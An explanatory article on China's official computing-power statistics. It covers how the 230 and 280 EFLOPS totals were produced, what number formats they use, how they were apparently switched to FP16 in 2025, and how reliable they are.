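# China's official computing power figures: 230 EFLOPS at the end of 2023 and what the number means

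## What did China report, and what does an EFLOPS measure?

China's government publishes a running total of the computing power of the country's data centres, AI computing centres and supercomputers. The total was about 230 EFLOPS at the end of 2023, second in the world by the government's own ranking, and about 280 at the end of 2024. One EFLOPS is 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. The totals appear in ministers' speeches, policy targets and news stories about AI, often with no mention of the kind of arithmetic. This matters because the same chip can be nearly thirty times faster at one kind than at another.

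### Where the 230 came from

The 230 EFLOPS figure comes from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecommunications and the electronics industry and leads national planning for computing infrastructure. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, publishes white papers that explain the statistics and add some of its own. The National Data Administration (NDA) formally opened in October 2023, according to *国家信息化发展报告（2023年）* (2024), a state report on the spread of information technology. It coordinates the planning and building of what policy documents call "Digital China", and its annual report on that programme includes the national computing total.

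On 19 January 2024, MIIT official Tao Qing told a press conference that China's computing power ranked second in the world in 2023. Neither Global Times' *China makes great strides in computing power, 5G in 2023* (2024) nor the longer record of her answer in the trade newspaper 中国电子报, *工信部解读2023年工业和信息化热点* (2024), gives a figure in EFLOPS. The NDA gave one on 24 May 2024, when it released its report at the Digital China Summit in Fuzhou, according to CGTN's *Digital boom elevates China to No. 2 spot in terms of computing power* (2024). The full text of that report, *数字中国发展报告（2023年）* (2024), is dated June 2024. It gives the total as 230 EFLOPS, with more than 8.1 million standard server racks in use, and a footnote cites MIIT as the source.

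The NDA published the ministry's number, and others repeated it. CAICT's blue book on advanced computing, *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* (2025), also gives 230 EFLOPS, alongside a larger total of 435 EFLOPS that CAICT calculates from server shipments. The agreement among several official documents does little to confirm the 230 figure, because they contain no sign that anyone outside the ministry did a separate count.

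### Operations, rates and number formats

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, a binary version of scientific notation with a sign, significant digits, and an exponent that sets the position of the point. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of two such numbers, and FLOPS is the number of these operations per second. A PFLOPS (petaflops) is 10^15 operations per second and an EFLOPS (exaflops) is 10^18, or 1,000 PFLOPS, so 230 EFLOPS is 2.3 × 10^20 operations per second.

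EFLOPS is a measure of speed. Like an engine's horsepower rating, a computer's EFLOPS rating does not depend on how long the machine runs. The amount of calculation, such as that needed to train an AI model, is speed multiplied by time. One EFLOPS sustained for a day comes to 8.64 × 10^22 operations (10^18 operations per second × 86,400 seconds). The official totals are speeds, so they do not measure how much calculating China did in 2023.

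The length of the numbers also matters. FP64, FP32 and FP16 are floating-point formats that use 64, 32 and 16 bits to hold roughly sixteen, seven and three significant decimal digits. Many scientific simulations need the long format because rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps. Neural networks work surprisingly well with less precise numbers, and developers train and run them largely in 16 bits or fewer. Shorter numbers also need smaller circuits and less data transfer to and from memory, so a chip can process many more of them per second.

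The speed gained from lower precision depends on the chip. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor, went on sale in 2022. For the most powerful version, Nvidia's data sheet lists 34 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 67 trillion in FP32, about twice as many. In FP16 the chip reaches about 989 trillion, almost fifteen times its FP32 speed, because it has special circuits for multiplying whole blocks of numbers at once. The data sheet lists 1,979 trillion for FP16, but that figure assumes the chip can skip half of one set of numbers because they are zeros.

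Reaching one EFLOPS takes about 29,400 H100 chips in FP64, 14,900 in FP32, or just over 1,000 in FP16. Without the number format, a reader can't tell which of these counts applies.

The NDA's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), the next edition of the Digital China report, prints "FP32" right after its figure of 280 EFLOPS for 2024. The edition with the 230 figure has no such label, but the glossary to MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) suggests that it also refers to FP32. The glossary equates one EFLOPS with approximately five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, 500,000 mainstream server processors, or 2 million notebook computers. The TOP500 ranking of supercomputers gives Tianhe-2A a theoretical peak of about 100 PFLOPS in FP64, so five of them would provide only half an EFLOPS. In FP32, the theoretical peak of the machine's processors is twice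 as high, so five would provide about one EFLOPS. This is an inference from a rough equivalence, and MIIT does not state the precision, but it matches the label that the NDA used a year and a half later.

### The three kinds of computing power

The same glossary defines computing power as the ability of a data centre's servers to process data and output the result, and it gives the total as a plain sum:

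total compute = general compute + intelligent compute + supercomputing

CAICT uses the same scope. Its white paper *中国综合算力评价白皮书（2023年）* (2023), which rates computing, storage and networks together, lists these three kinds in a footnote as the coverage of the national total for 2022. Chinese policy texts, including the opening of the action plan, also use "computing power" more loosely to include data storage and network capacity, but the EFLOPS figures exclude both.

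General compute is the computing power of ordinary servers built around CPUs, the all-purpose processors that run websites, databases and office systems. For example, the cloud platforms of China's provincial governments each have 270,000 processor cores on average and host more than 1,000 government applications, according to the NDA's report for 2023. The action plan's rule of thumb implies about 2 trillion operations per second for each server CPU (10^18 ÷ 500,000), far fewer than an H100 performs.

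Intelligent compute is the Chinese term for the computing power of servers with AI accelerators, which are graphics processors (GPUs) and other chips that do huge numbers of similar calculations at once. In March 2023 the Tianjin Artificial Intelligence Computing Center had its first 100 PFLOPS (0.1 EFLOPS) running, with another 200 to follow for a total of 0.3 EFLOPS, according to a photo caption in Global Times' *China's computing power ranks world's second in 2023* (2024). The caption does not give a number format, and the figure is ambiguous without one. If the 100 PFLOPS are in FP16, the same machines would add far less than 0.1 EFLOPS to a national total in FP32.

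Supercomputing covers the large machines that research centres build mainly for scientific and engineering work. One is Tianhe Xingyi, which a caption in Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) describes as the new-generation system of the National Supercomputer Center in Guangzhou. China had 14 national supercomputing centres at the end of 2023.

The three categories overlap slightly. The action plan describes an intelligent computing centre as containing both CPUs and accelerators, so the type of centre is not enough to identify the kind of compute inside.

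### The series from 2022 to 2024

In April 2023, China's State Council relayed on its website the ministry's total for the end of 2022, which was 180 EFLOPS, already second in the world. On 19 August 2023, Jin Zhuanglong, then the minister, told a computing conference in Yinchuan that the total had reached 197 EFLOPS and that only the United States had more (Li, 2023, *MIIT: China's computing power reaches 197EFLOPS, ranking second in the world*). The total for the end of 2023 was 230 EFLOPS.

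The figure for the end of 2024, 280 EFLOPS, came out in the spring of 2025. The NDA's report credits it to the National Development and Reform Commission (China's economic planning agency), MIIT and the NDA itself, whereas the previous year's report credited MIIT alone. The new report also ranks China "among the world's leaders" instead of second, and does not explain the softer wording. China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) still attributes the total to MIIT, along with the 90 EFLOPS of it classed as intelligent computing.

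| Date | Total (EFLOPS) | Intelligent part (EFLOPS) | Growth of total over one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 180 | about 41 (inferred) | nearly 30% (CAICT) |
| Announced August 2023 | 197 | not given | – |
| End of 2023 | 230 | 70 | 27.8% (calculated) |
| End of 2024 | 280 | 90 | 21.7% (calculated) |

China's reported computing power grew 27.8% in 2023, from 180 to 230 EFLOPS, and 21.7% in 2024, from 230 to 280 EFLOPS. China added 50 EFLOPS in each year, so the growth rate fell because the base was larger. Official texts give growth of about 30% for 2023, which is a generous rounding of 27.8%.

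The August figure suggests oddly uneven growth in 2023. The total rose by 17 EFLOPS from the start of the year to the announcement and by 33 in the remaining four and a half months. Perhaps a lot of equipment came online in the autumn, but the minister may equally have been using data from some months earlier, since the announcement has no precise cut-off date.

The 2023 figure for intelligent compute is well documented. The NDA's report for that year puts it at 70 EFLOPS, up by more than 70%, with a share of over 30% (70 ÷ 230 is 30.4%), and again cites MIIT as the source. That growth rate implies about 41 EFLOPS, or slightly less, at the end of 2022 (70 ÷ 1.7). Intelligent compute would then account for about 29 of the 50 EFLOPS that China added in 2023, which is consistent with the state informatization report, where the intelligent share of new capacity is more than half.

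The 2024 figures are harder to explain. Intelligent computing capacity grew only 29%, from 70 to 90 EFLOPS, in a year when Chinese companies were putting large sums into AI. The remainder of the total went from 160 to 190, so ordinary servers and supercomputers supplied 30 of the 50 new EFLOPS and AI chips just 20. Rounding doesn't explain the slowdown, because even if the true values were 65 and 95, the growth would be 46%, well below the previous year's 70%. The *全国数据资源调查报告（2024年）*, a national survey of data resources that the NDA organised with other departments, repeats the 280 and the 90 and puts the intelligent share at 32%, against 30% in 2023. It also reports that the computing capacity of big state-owned enterprises grew by nearly 300% in 2024 and that of data technology companies nearly doubled. Both groups can grow faster than the country as a whole, but the contrast is large.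 The survey doesn't independently confirm the total of 280, which a footnote traces to the website of the Digital China Summit.

### The targets for 2023 to 2025

MIIT and five other bodies, including the central bank and the education ministry, issued the action plan in October 2023. It set yearly targets for total computing power and for the share of it that is intelligent computing. Multiplying the two gives the plan's implied target for intelligent computing power.

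| End of year | Target total (EFLOPS) | Reported total | Target intelligent share | Implied intelligent compute (EFLOPS) | Reported intelligent compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 220 | 230 | 25% | 55 | 70 |
| 2024 | 260 | 280 | 30% | 78 | 90 |
| 2025 | 300 | none found | 35% | 105 | none found in FP32 |

China beat the plan's targets for both total and intelligent computing power in each of the first two years, but the targets were low. When the plan came out, the 2023 deadline was less than three months away and the minister had already announced 197 EFLOPS. The targets also assumed that growth would slow to 22% in 2023, 18% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, when officials had been describing a trend of nearly 30% a year. If the total had kept growing by 30% a year from 180 EFLOPS, it would have passed 300 by the end of 2024. The target for the number of intelligent computing centres was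 even easier to meet. It was 50 by 2025, and the NDA's report counted 60 at the end of 2023, including only those with at least 500 AI cards.

No official total for the end of 2025 on the old basis, with all three kinds of compute combined in FP32, has come to light. Officials gave a figure of 1,590 EFLOPS for intelligent compute alone. Xinhua attributed it to the vice-minister Zhang Yunming in January 2026, and 高 (2026), in *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*, quotes it from the NDA's latest report with the label FP16, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of 90 EFLOPS. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) and the other press accounts of that report don't mention a total for all three kinds, though a less prominent source may have one. Whether China met its target of 300 EFLOPS in FP32 is therefore unconfirmed, but a shortfall would be surprising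 because the target was only 7% above the total reported for 2024.

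## How are the national totals defined and calculated?

The definition of computing power in MIIT's glossary covers only servers in data centres, so the total excludes phones, laptops and cars. The glossary sets no minimum size for a data centre and has no rule on idle servers.

CAICT's blue book gives two totals, both in FP32. The infrastructure measure, 230 EFLOPS, covers data centres and other computing centres, while the equipment measure, 435 EFLOPS, covers servers shipped and supercomputers.

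| End of 2023, EFLOPS in FP32 | Infrastructure measure | Equipment measure |
|---|---|---|
| General compute | 160, including supercomputing (calculated) | 140.4 |
| Intelligent compute | 70 | 289.4 |
| Supercomputing | no separate figure found | 5.1 |
| Total | 230 | 435 |
| Intelligent share | 30% | 66.5% |

The gap between the two totals has widened. CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022) put them at 140 and 202 EFLOPS for 2021, and for 2022 they were 180 and 302. Comparing the 180 for 2022 with the 435 for 2023 gives a false growth rate of 142%, because it mixes the two totals.

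### The infrastructure measure

The only formula for this measure that has come to light is in CAICT's *中国算力发展指数白皮书（2023年）* (2023), the white paper that preceded the blue book:

infrastructure compute = sum of data centre compute + sum of intelligent computing centre compute

CAICT used the formula to score provinces, with its own statistics on the centres, but the same white paper cites MIIT for the national total. The ministry therefore probably used the formula to reach 230 EFLOPS, though this is not certain. The formula leaves out supercomputing centres, which the glossary includes, but at 5.1 EFLOPS they would make up only about 2% of the total.

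A bigger gap is that the formula adds up the centres' computing power without explaining how each centre is measured. Operators might report a figure for their own machines, or officials might multiply a count of servers by an average speed. The blue book doesn't clarify this, because CAICT had by then dropped infrastructure compute from its provincial index, partly due to data availability. The book still gives the 230 EFLOPS total, but no longer includes a formula.

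### The equipment measure

CAICT documents its own total much better. For ordinary servers the formula is:

general compute = sum over the last six years of (servers shipped in the year × average speed of a server that year)

CAICT uses the same formula for AI servers, but with the shipments and speeds of those servers. The shipment data come from market research firms such as IDC and Gartner. For supercomputers, CAICT adds up the computing power of individual machines, using the TOP500 list, a Chinese ranking of the top 100 and information from manufacturers.

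The formula counts a server shipped in 2019 at the average speed for that year. It keeps the server at full value through 2024 and drops it from the 2025 total. It doesn't adjust for servers that broke down early, never left a warehouse, or are still running in their seventh year.

The six-year total of ordinary servers rose from 20.91 million in 2022 to 21.90 million in 2023, although China shipped 3.89 million in 2023. About 2.9 million servers from 2017 must therefore have dropped out of the six-year window (20.91 + 3.89 − 21.90). The count of AI servers rose from 820,000 to 1.14 million on shipments of 330,000, so only about 10,000 dropped out. These are inferences from rounded figures, but the small number of AI servers dropping out helps to explain why intelligent compute grew 62% on this measure in 2023 and general compute only 17%.

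The two measures also distribute computing power differently across provinces. CAICT divides the equipment total among provinces by their share of the server market. In 2022, Beijing, Guangdong, Zhejiang, Shanghai and Jiangsu took 79% of the market for ordinary servers and 90% for AI servers. The top ten provinces on the infrastructure measure included Hebei, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, which have large data centre clusters that do much of their work for customers elsewhere.

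### Why the result is a peak speed

The average speed in the formula comes from the specifications of the processors:

server speed = processor chips × FP32 operations per clock cycle × clock speed × cores per chip

A core is a part of the chip that can run its own stream of instructions, and the clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. Suppose a server has two chips with 24 cores each, running at 2.6 billion cycles per second, and each core can do 32 operations per cycle. Its speed is 2 × 24 × 2.6 billion × 32, or about 4 trillion operations per second. The speed per chip is about 2 trillion, which matches the action plan's rule of thumb.

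The formula gives peak performance, the speed a server would reach if every core did the maximum number of operations in every cycle. Real servers do fewer. A database, for example, spends much of its time fetching records, and a core does no arithmetic while it waits for data. Because peak performance is a property of the hardware, a server that nobody has switched on counts the same as one that runs all day.

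### Converting everything to FP32

The server speed formula is for FP32. CAICT rates AI servers in FP16 and supercomputers in FP64, then converts both to FP32 to add the three kinds of computing power together. Neither the blue book nor the 2023 white paper states the conversion factors.

Converting to FP32 typically about doubles the figure for supercomputers and lowers the figure for AI servers by an amount that depends on the chip. Nvidia's V100, a leading AI chip of the late 2010s, performs 125 trillion operations per second in FP16 and 15.7 trillion in FP32, a ratio of about eight. The ratio is sixteen for its successor, the A100 (312 and 19.5), and only 3.4 for the H20 (148 and 44), which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules. A statistician could also divide by two, because an FP16 number has half as many bits as an FP32 number. Someone converting a national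 total has to choose an average factor for a changing mix of chips or apply a separate factor to each model.

### Why the AI share is 30% on one measure and two-thirds on the other

The equipment measure is larger, but not, it seems, because it counts more machines. It covers about 23 million ordinary and AI servers, while the blue book reports more than 25 million servers in use in China's data centres at the end of 2023.

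The two measures nearly agree outside AI compute, where the infrastructure measure gives 160 EFLOPS and the equipment measure 145.5. Dividing the 160 EFLOPS by 25 million servers gives 6.4 trillion operations per second per server, and dividing CAICT's 140.4 EFLOPS by 21.9 million servers also gives 6.4 trillion. This match may be partly luck, since the same division for 2022 gives about 7.0 and 5.7 trillion. The 205 EFLOPS difference between the totals comes entirely from AI compute, where CAICT counts 289.4 EFLOPS and the ministry 70.

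The ministry's count may miss AI servers that companies keep in their own facilities, but it would have to miss a great many to explain the gap with CAICT's estimate. CAICT estimates that internet companies hold 52% of intelligent compute. Excluding their entire share from CAICT's total would still leave about 139 EFLOPS, twice the ministry's figure for intelligent compute.

Different conversion factors would explain the gap more easily. Suppose the ministry divides FP16 speeds by eight and CAICT divides them by two. Converting back to FP16 then gives:

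- infrastructure measure: 70 × 8 = 560 EFLOPS
- equipment measure: 289.4 × 2 = 579 EFLOPS

The two results are only 3% apart, but neither body has confirmed the inference that they convert similar hardware in different ways. The close match is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any two conversion factors with a ratio of about four to one would produce it. Still, the ratio between the published figures looks stable. CAICT's figure for intelligent compute was 4.1 times the ministry's in 2023 and about 4.4 times in 2022 (178.5 against roughly 41), as one would expect if the inference is correct.

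CAICT's figure can also be checked against the number of AI servers. Spread over 1.14 million machines, 289.4 EFLOPS is 254 trillion operations per second per server in FP32. Converting to FP16 with a factor of two gives an average of about 510 trillion, which is plausible for a mix of large and small machines. A factor of eight gives about 2,030 trillion. A server with eight V100 chips reaches 1,000 trillion, and one with eight A100 chips about 2,500 trillion. Because the A100 only came out in 2020, an average of 2,030 trillion across servers shipped since 2018 is hard to believe.

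An estimate by IDC and the server maker Inspur fits less well. Gu (2025) reported their figure of 725.3 EFLOPS of intelligent compute for 2024, up 74.1%, which implies about 417 for 2023 (725.3 ÷ 1.741). If that is an FP16 figure, it is well below the 560 to 579 calculated above. IDC may count fewer machines, or the ministry may have used a conversion factor closer to six than eight for that year. Different conversions are still the most likely reason for most of the gap between 30% and two-thirds, but the actual factors are unknown.

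### The change to FP16 in 2025

The official figures for intelligent compute jumped in 2025. The total at the end of 2024 was 90 EFLOPS, while MIIT's figure for the first quarter of 2025 was 748 EFLOPS. In August, vice-minister Xiong Jijun told a conference in Datong that intelligent compute had reached 788 EFLOPS by the end of June, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025), which gives no number format. The NDA also switched to the higher figures. Its head, Liu Liehong, gave a total of 780,000 PFLOPS (780 EFLOPS) five days after Xiong spoke, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025).

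The later figures are in FP16, and the best evidence is an official growth rate from a year later. Xinhua's Chinese-language report of a State Council press conference in July 2026 gives intelligent compute at the end of June as "2185EFLOPS（FP16）", up 177% on the year. Dividing 2,185 by 2.77 gives 789, so the government treats the 788 of June 2025 as part of the same FP16 series. The 748 must belong to it too, because otherwise the format would have changed between two quarters and happened to leave the figure almost the same.

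The size of the jump fits this explanation. Multiplying the 90 EFLOPS by eight gives 720, close to both the IDC estimate for 2024 and the ministry's figure for the following quarter. There is no known official announcement of the change, and no known table that gives the same year in both formats, so the factor of eight is again an inference. The reason for the change is also unclear. FP16 is closer to the way developers use AI chips, CAICT was already using it to rate AI servers, and it produces a much larger total.

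### Two misreadings

People's Daily's *China's intelligent computing power to grow over 40% in 2025* (2025) described the 788 EFLOPS as a "significant increase" on the 90 of six months earlier. Taken literally, these figures mean that China's AI computing power grew almost ninefold in half a year, yet the article's headline forecast growth of only a little over 40% for all of 2025. If FP16 figures are divided by eight to convert them to FP32, 788 EFLOPS would be about 99, so the real increase was probably nearer 10%.

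The other error is in People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025), which stated that the 748 EFLOPS made up 35% of the country's total computing power. That would make the total about 2,137 EFLOPS (748 ÷ 0.35), more than seven times the 280 reported for the end of 2024. The 35% most likely comes from the FP32 series, where the intelligent computing share was 32% at the end of 2024 and the action plan's target for 2025 was 35%. The newspaper seems to have combined an amount in one format with a percentage in another.

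Another figure in that article shows how much the number format can affect the share of intelligent compute. The eight hubs of "East Data, West Computing", a national programme to shift data processing to inland regions, had 215.5 EFLOPS in early 2025, of which 80.8% was intelligent compute. That is about 174 EFLOPS, nearly double the 90 reported for the whole country at the end of 2024, so the intelligent compute must be in FP16. If the other 41 EFLOPS are in FP32, the total mixes two formats. Dividing the intelligent compute by eight would reduce it to about 22 EFLOPS and its share from 81% to about 34%, for the same servers.

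### The FP16 series and the target for 2030

The new series covers intelligent compute only.

| End of | Intelligent compute (EFLOPS, FP16) | Growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 748 | – |
| June 2025 | 788 | 5% in three months |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 102% in six months |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 18% in three months |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16% in three months |
| 2030 (target) | 9,800 | – |

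Some reports omit the FP16 label. Global Times gave the NDA's figure for December 2025 without it, although 高 had included it. Vice-minister Zhang Yunming announced the March 2026 figure in April. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reported that figure without the format, but *MIIT sets three year AI+ telecoms plan*, which summarizes a later policy, identifies it as FP16. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) also omits the format, which the agency's Chinese-language report included.

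The doubling in the second half of 2025 stands out because intelligent compute had grown only 5% in the quarter before. Standard server racks in use rose 27% over the same six months, from 10.85 million to 13.73 million. New racks full of faster chips could account for much of the increase. Wider counting could too, because only ten provincial-level regions had connected their systems to MIIT's national computing platform in August 2025. The official texts don't separate the two effects.

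Hu Jianbo, director of the National Institute of Data Development, put intelligent compute at 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) in June 2026, up 50.9% since the end of 2025, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). That growth rate implies the same starting point of 1,590 EFLOPS, but Hu's June total is 10% higher than the ministry's 2,185. A difference in format would produce a larger gap, so the two bodies probably counted different sets of machines or used different estimates for recent additions.

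MIIT's five-year plan for the information and communications industry, published in September 2026, sets the 2030 target for intelligent compute at 9,800 EFLOPS, up from 1,590 in 2025. Its table of indicators does not specify a number format, but the 2025 figure is identical to the NDA's FP16 figure, so the target is almost certainly in FP16 too. Reaching it would take growth of about 44% a year from the end of 2025, or about 40% a year from the June 2026 level. Both rates are far below the 177% that China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports alongside the target.

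The table has no target for total compute, so the 9,800 can't be compared directly with the 300 EFLOPS that the action plan set for 2025. The closest comparison is with the 105 EFLOPS of intelligent compute that the plan implied. Dividing 9,800 by eight converts it to about 1,225 EFLOPS in FP32, nearly twelve times the 105. Without the conversion, the target looks more than ninety times as high.

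## How reliable are the official figures?

A national computing total can mislead if some of the servers don't exist, if officials count them inconsistently, or if they sit idle. The evidence that the servers exist is fairly good. Much less is public about how officials count them, and the data on how much they are used are patchy.

### Checking the total against server counts

The 2023 statistics include a count of servers, so readers can check the EFLOPS figure against it. The 25 million servers in use would supply about 160 EFLOPS at the average speed that CAICT's blue book implies for an ordinary server. This matches the ministry's total excluding intelligent compute.

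A rougher check replaces CAICT's average speed with the rule of thumb in the official glossary of data centre terms, 2 trillion operations per second per processor. With two processors per server, 25 million servers would reach only 100 EFLOPS. But that figure corresponds to a fairly modest chip. Many Intel server processors sold since 2017 can do 64 operations per clock cycle, twice as many as the chip in the earlier worked example, and if all the servers used those, the total would be about 200 EFLOPS. The reported 160 is therefore plausible, but 120 or 180 would be too.

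The number of servers also fits the space and power available. China had 8.1 million standard racks at the end of 2023, each counted as 2.5 kilowatts of capacity, and nearly 60% of them were occupied. Dividing 25 million servers among about 4.9 million occupied racks gives roughly five servers per rack and 490 watts per server, which is reasonable for an ordinary two-processor machine. AI servers draw several kilowatts each, so the other servers would have somewhat less power available.

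These calculations are inferences and fall well short of an audit. The NDA supplied both the rack and server counts, so the calculations would not detect an exaggeration that inflated both together. CAICT belongs to the ministry, but it bases its speed figures on shipment data from market research firms. Those firms sell their data to server makers, who know their own sales, so a large fabrication in the data would be hard to hide. The calculations also provide almost no evidence about the 70 EFLOPS of intelligent compute, for which chip sales are a better test.

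### Who reports the numbers

The companies that run the data centres report their own figures. The ministry orders a survey, and local authorities pass the order on. In January 2024 Shanghai's industry commission, 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2024), gave data centre companies eight days to return forms about their sites with a company stamp. The survey covered sites of more than 100 standard racks, whether in use, under construction or planned. It used four forms, including one for "edge" data centres, which are small sites close to users. The same threshold and forms appear in 上海市经济和信息化委员会 (2022), so the method was in place before 2023.

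The Shanghai survey forms were due on 26 January 2024, a week after the ministry announced that China ranked second in the world for 2023, so the ministry must have based that ranking on something other than the survey. It had time to use the survey for the 230 EFLOPS figure, which the NDA published in May, but no known document confirms that it did.

Data collection became more systematic in 2025. In January, the Shanghai commission issued a new notice telling operators to enter each site in the online register of the China Computing Power Platform, a national service that the ministry oversees. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission, the ministry and the NDA ran a joint national survey. For this survey, Shanghai gave telecom operators, cloud providers and computing companies five days to report their computing power, rack occupancy, number of chips and share of Chinese-made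 chips. It made each company primarily responsible for the data it reported and promised to trace errors and hold companies to account.

The joint survey asked for data as of midnight on 31 March 2025. The first known official figure in FP16, 748 EFLOPS, is also for the end of that quarter. If the survey counted chips, officials could have calculated an FP16 total directly from the hardware instead of converting an older total. The survey may explain the switch to FP16, but this is a guess based on the dates.

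No published audit of the computing figures is known. The ministry does inspect data centres, but for energy efficiency. The procedure in its February 2024 inspection manual includes a self-check by the company and an initial review. An inspector might notice if a whole hall of servers were missing, but a company could pass with the wrong EFLOPS figure on its form.

The survey covers telecom sites, since the April 2025 notice addressed telecom operators by name. It is less clear whether it covers company server rooms, such as those of banks or carmakers. The Shanghai notices address data centre, cloud and computing companies, and none mentions such rooms. The size threshold may also exclude some AI equipment. A hundred standard racks represent 250 kilowatts, enough for about 500 ordinary servers. The same power could run 24 of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 servers, which draw up to 10.2 kilowatts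 each, and their 192 chips would supply about 0.19 EFLOPS in FP16. The main survey could miss a site of that size unless its owner filled in the edge form.

### What national monitoring changes

Officials announced at an industry conference in Langfang on 13 September 2026 that the China Computing Power Platform now monitored computing power nationwide and was connected to the platforms of 31 provincial-level regions. Xinhua's *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测* (2026) lists unclear resource totals and late monitoring among the problems that led to the system, although the government had by then been publishing national totals for years. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said the system made it possible to establish how much computing power the country has and to follow how it runs.

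Automatic monitoring should improve the statistics by letting officials update the total more often than once a year and see whether machines are running. A register of individual sites also makes it harder to count the same site twice.

However, connecting 31 regional platforms does not mean that every data centre is connected. In July 2026 Gao Wen, director of the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, said that 70% of the country's computing resources were in a real-time database used by the NDA, according to IT之家's *中国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS，算力设施整体上架率达71.4%* (2026). That database may be separate from the ministry's platform, but the 30% outside it roughly indicates how much work remained two months before the announcement.

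The new system still relies partly on self-reporting. A 2026 notice from Shanghai's data bureau invited suppliers to join the city's monitoring platform and required them to connect their systems and report the type and scale of their computing power. Monitoring software can record how busy a machine is, but its peak speed comes from its chips' specifications, which the operator usually has to supply.

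Better coverage could also be mistaken for growth, as with the jump in late 2025. Officials would need to revise the earlier figures to separate the two, and no such revision is known.

### How long a server counts

CAICT's equipment measure assumes that every server lasts six years, which looks a little short for ordinary servers. At the end of 2023, data centres had about 2 million more servers in use than the six-year window included. If both counts are right, at least that many servers were over six years old, and more if some of the newer machines had broken down or were outside data centres.

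The exact server lifetime doesn't change the total much. One year's shipments make up about a sixth of the ordinary servers counted, and the oldest are slower than average, so changing the assumed lifetime by a year would move general compute by roughly 20 EFLOPS at most. The effect on AI servers was even smaller in 2023, because China had bought so few of them six years earlier. It will grow around 2029, when the large purchases of 2023 and later begin to drop out of the count.

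The ministry has not published a rule for when servers stop counting towards the infrastructure measure. Its surveys ask about data centres in use, so a server should drop out of the total once its operator removes it and updates the form.

### Incentives and possible double counting

National targets give officials a reason to report growth, and many cities have targets of their own. In *深圳市算力基础设施高质量发展行动计划（2024-2025）*, Shenzhen set 2025 goals of 14 EFLOPS of general compute (FP32), 25 EFLOPS of intelligent compute (FP16) and 2 EFLOPS of supercomputing (FP64). Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, advertises more than 125 EFLOPS and wants to become the world's "compute valley". According to 廉 (2026), the city has set aside 128 million yuan a year to support the industry, including 50 million in computing vouchers.

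Cities that want to build large data centres also have an incentive to report higher rack occupancy. The July 2024 national plan for greener data centres set a target of at least 60% occupancy for the end of 2025. Under the plan, a city whose existing data centres are less than half occupied overall should not normally plan new large ones.

There are also incentives to under-report. An operator with chips obtained in breach of American export rules may prefer to leave them off a form that asks for the number of chips. How much this lowers the total is unknown.

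No documented case has come to light of a company or local government inflating the national total, or of the ministry counting the same machines twice. This is only mildly reassuring, because the April 2025 notice forbade companies to disclose their survey data to anyone, which prevents outsiders from checking it against the facilities themselves.

Local figures show how such errors could happen. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告（2025年）*, a November 2025 study of AI computing centres, puts Shenzhen's intelligent compute at more than 62 EFLOPS in March 2025, including centres still under construction. Adding this figure to another city's completed capacity would overstate the total. The same study describes a city computing platform in Wuxi that offers 3,555 PFLOPS, of which 524 are outside the city. If Wuxi counted the full amount and the host cities counted the machines located there, those 524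 PFLOPS would be counted twice. The April 2025 survey's questions to each city cover facilities built within its borders, which guards against this double counting.

Operators can also exaggerate what their chips can do together. In early 2025, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, summarised a Chinese press report in which An Lin of Alibaba Cloud described "fake 10,000-GPU clusters". The owners of these clusters have 10,000 AI chips but have spread them over several data centres. The chips exist, and adding up their peak speeds gives a correct total, but they can't work as a single machine to train a large AI model, which is what a buyer would expect from a cluster of that size.

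### How much of the capacity is in use

The glossary defines the most widely reported "utilisation rate", also called rack occupancy (上架率), as the number of racks in use divided by the total number. The rate was nearly 60% nationally in 2023 and about 63% in mid-2024 in the eight hubs of the "East Data, West Computing" programme.

The national rate reached 71.4% in June 2026. Xinhua's English report called this the "overall utilization rate" of computing facilities, which sounds like the share of time the machines spend working. *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS* (周 and 唐, 2026), Xinhua's Chinese report of the same press conference, called it rack occupancy. The two rates can differ widely, since a rack full of idle servers counts as occupied. The 2025 criteria for China's national green data centres score rack occupancy and equipment load separately.

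Low rack occupancy doesn't mean that much of the reported computing power is idle, because an empty rack contains no servers and should add nothing to the total. With 60% of racks occupied, all 230 EFLOPS could in principle have been fully used.

There are fewer figures on how much AI chips are used. ChinaTalk reports an estimate by the Chinese outlet TMTPost that AI computing centres offered 1.7 billion card-hours (one card-hour is one AI chip available for one hour) in the first half of 2024 and customers used 560 million, or about 32%. The capacity offered equals about 390,000 chips available around the clock (1.7 billion ÷ 4,368 hours). CAICT counted 1.14 million AI servers at the end of 2023, most of which would hold several chips, so the estimate probably covers only a small part of the country's AI hardware. It shows that most of the capacity at the centres it covers sat idle, but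 it isn't a national average.

According to the two press reports, chips sat idle partly because companies and local governments rushed to buy them in 2023 without the skills to run them. The buyers often put them in scattered data centres with few customers nearby. Demand for training then slowed in 2024 as many companies stopped developing their own large models. The government responded by restricting approvals for new data centres outside the eight hubs.

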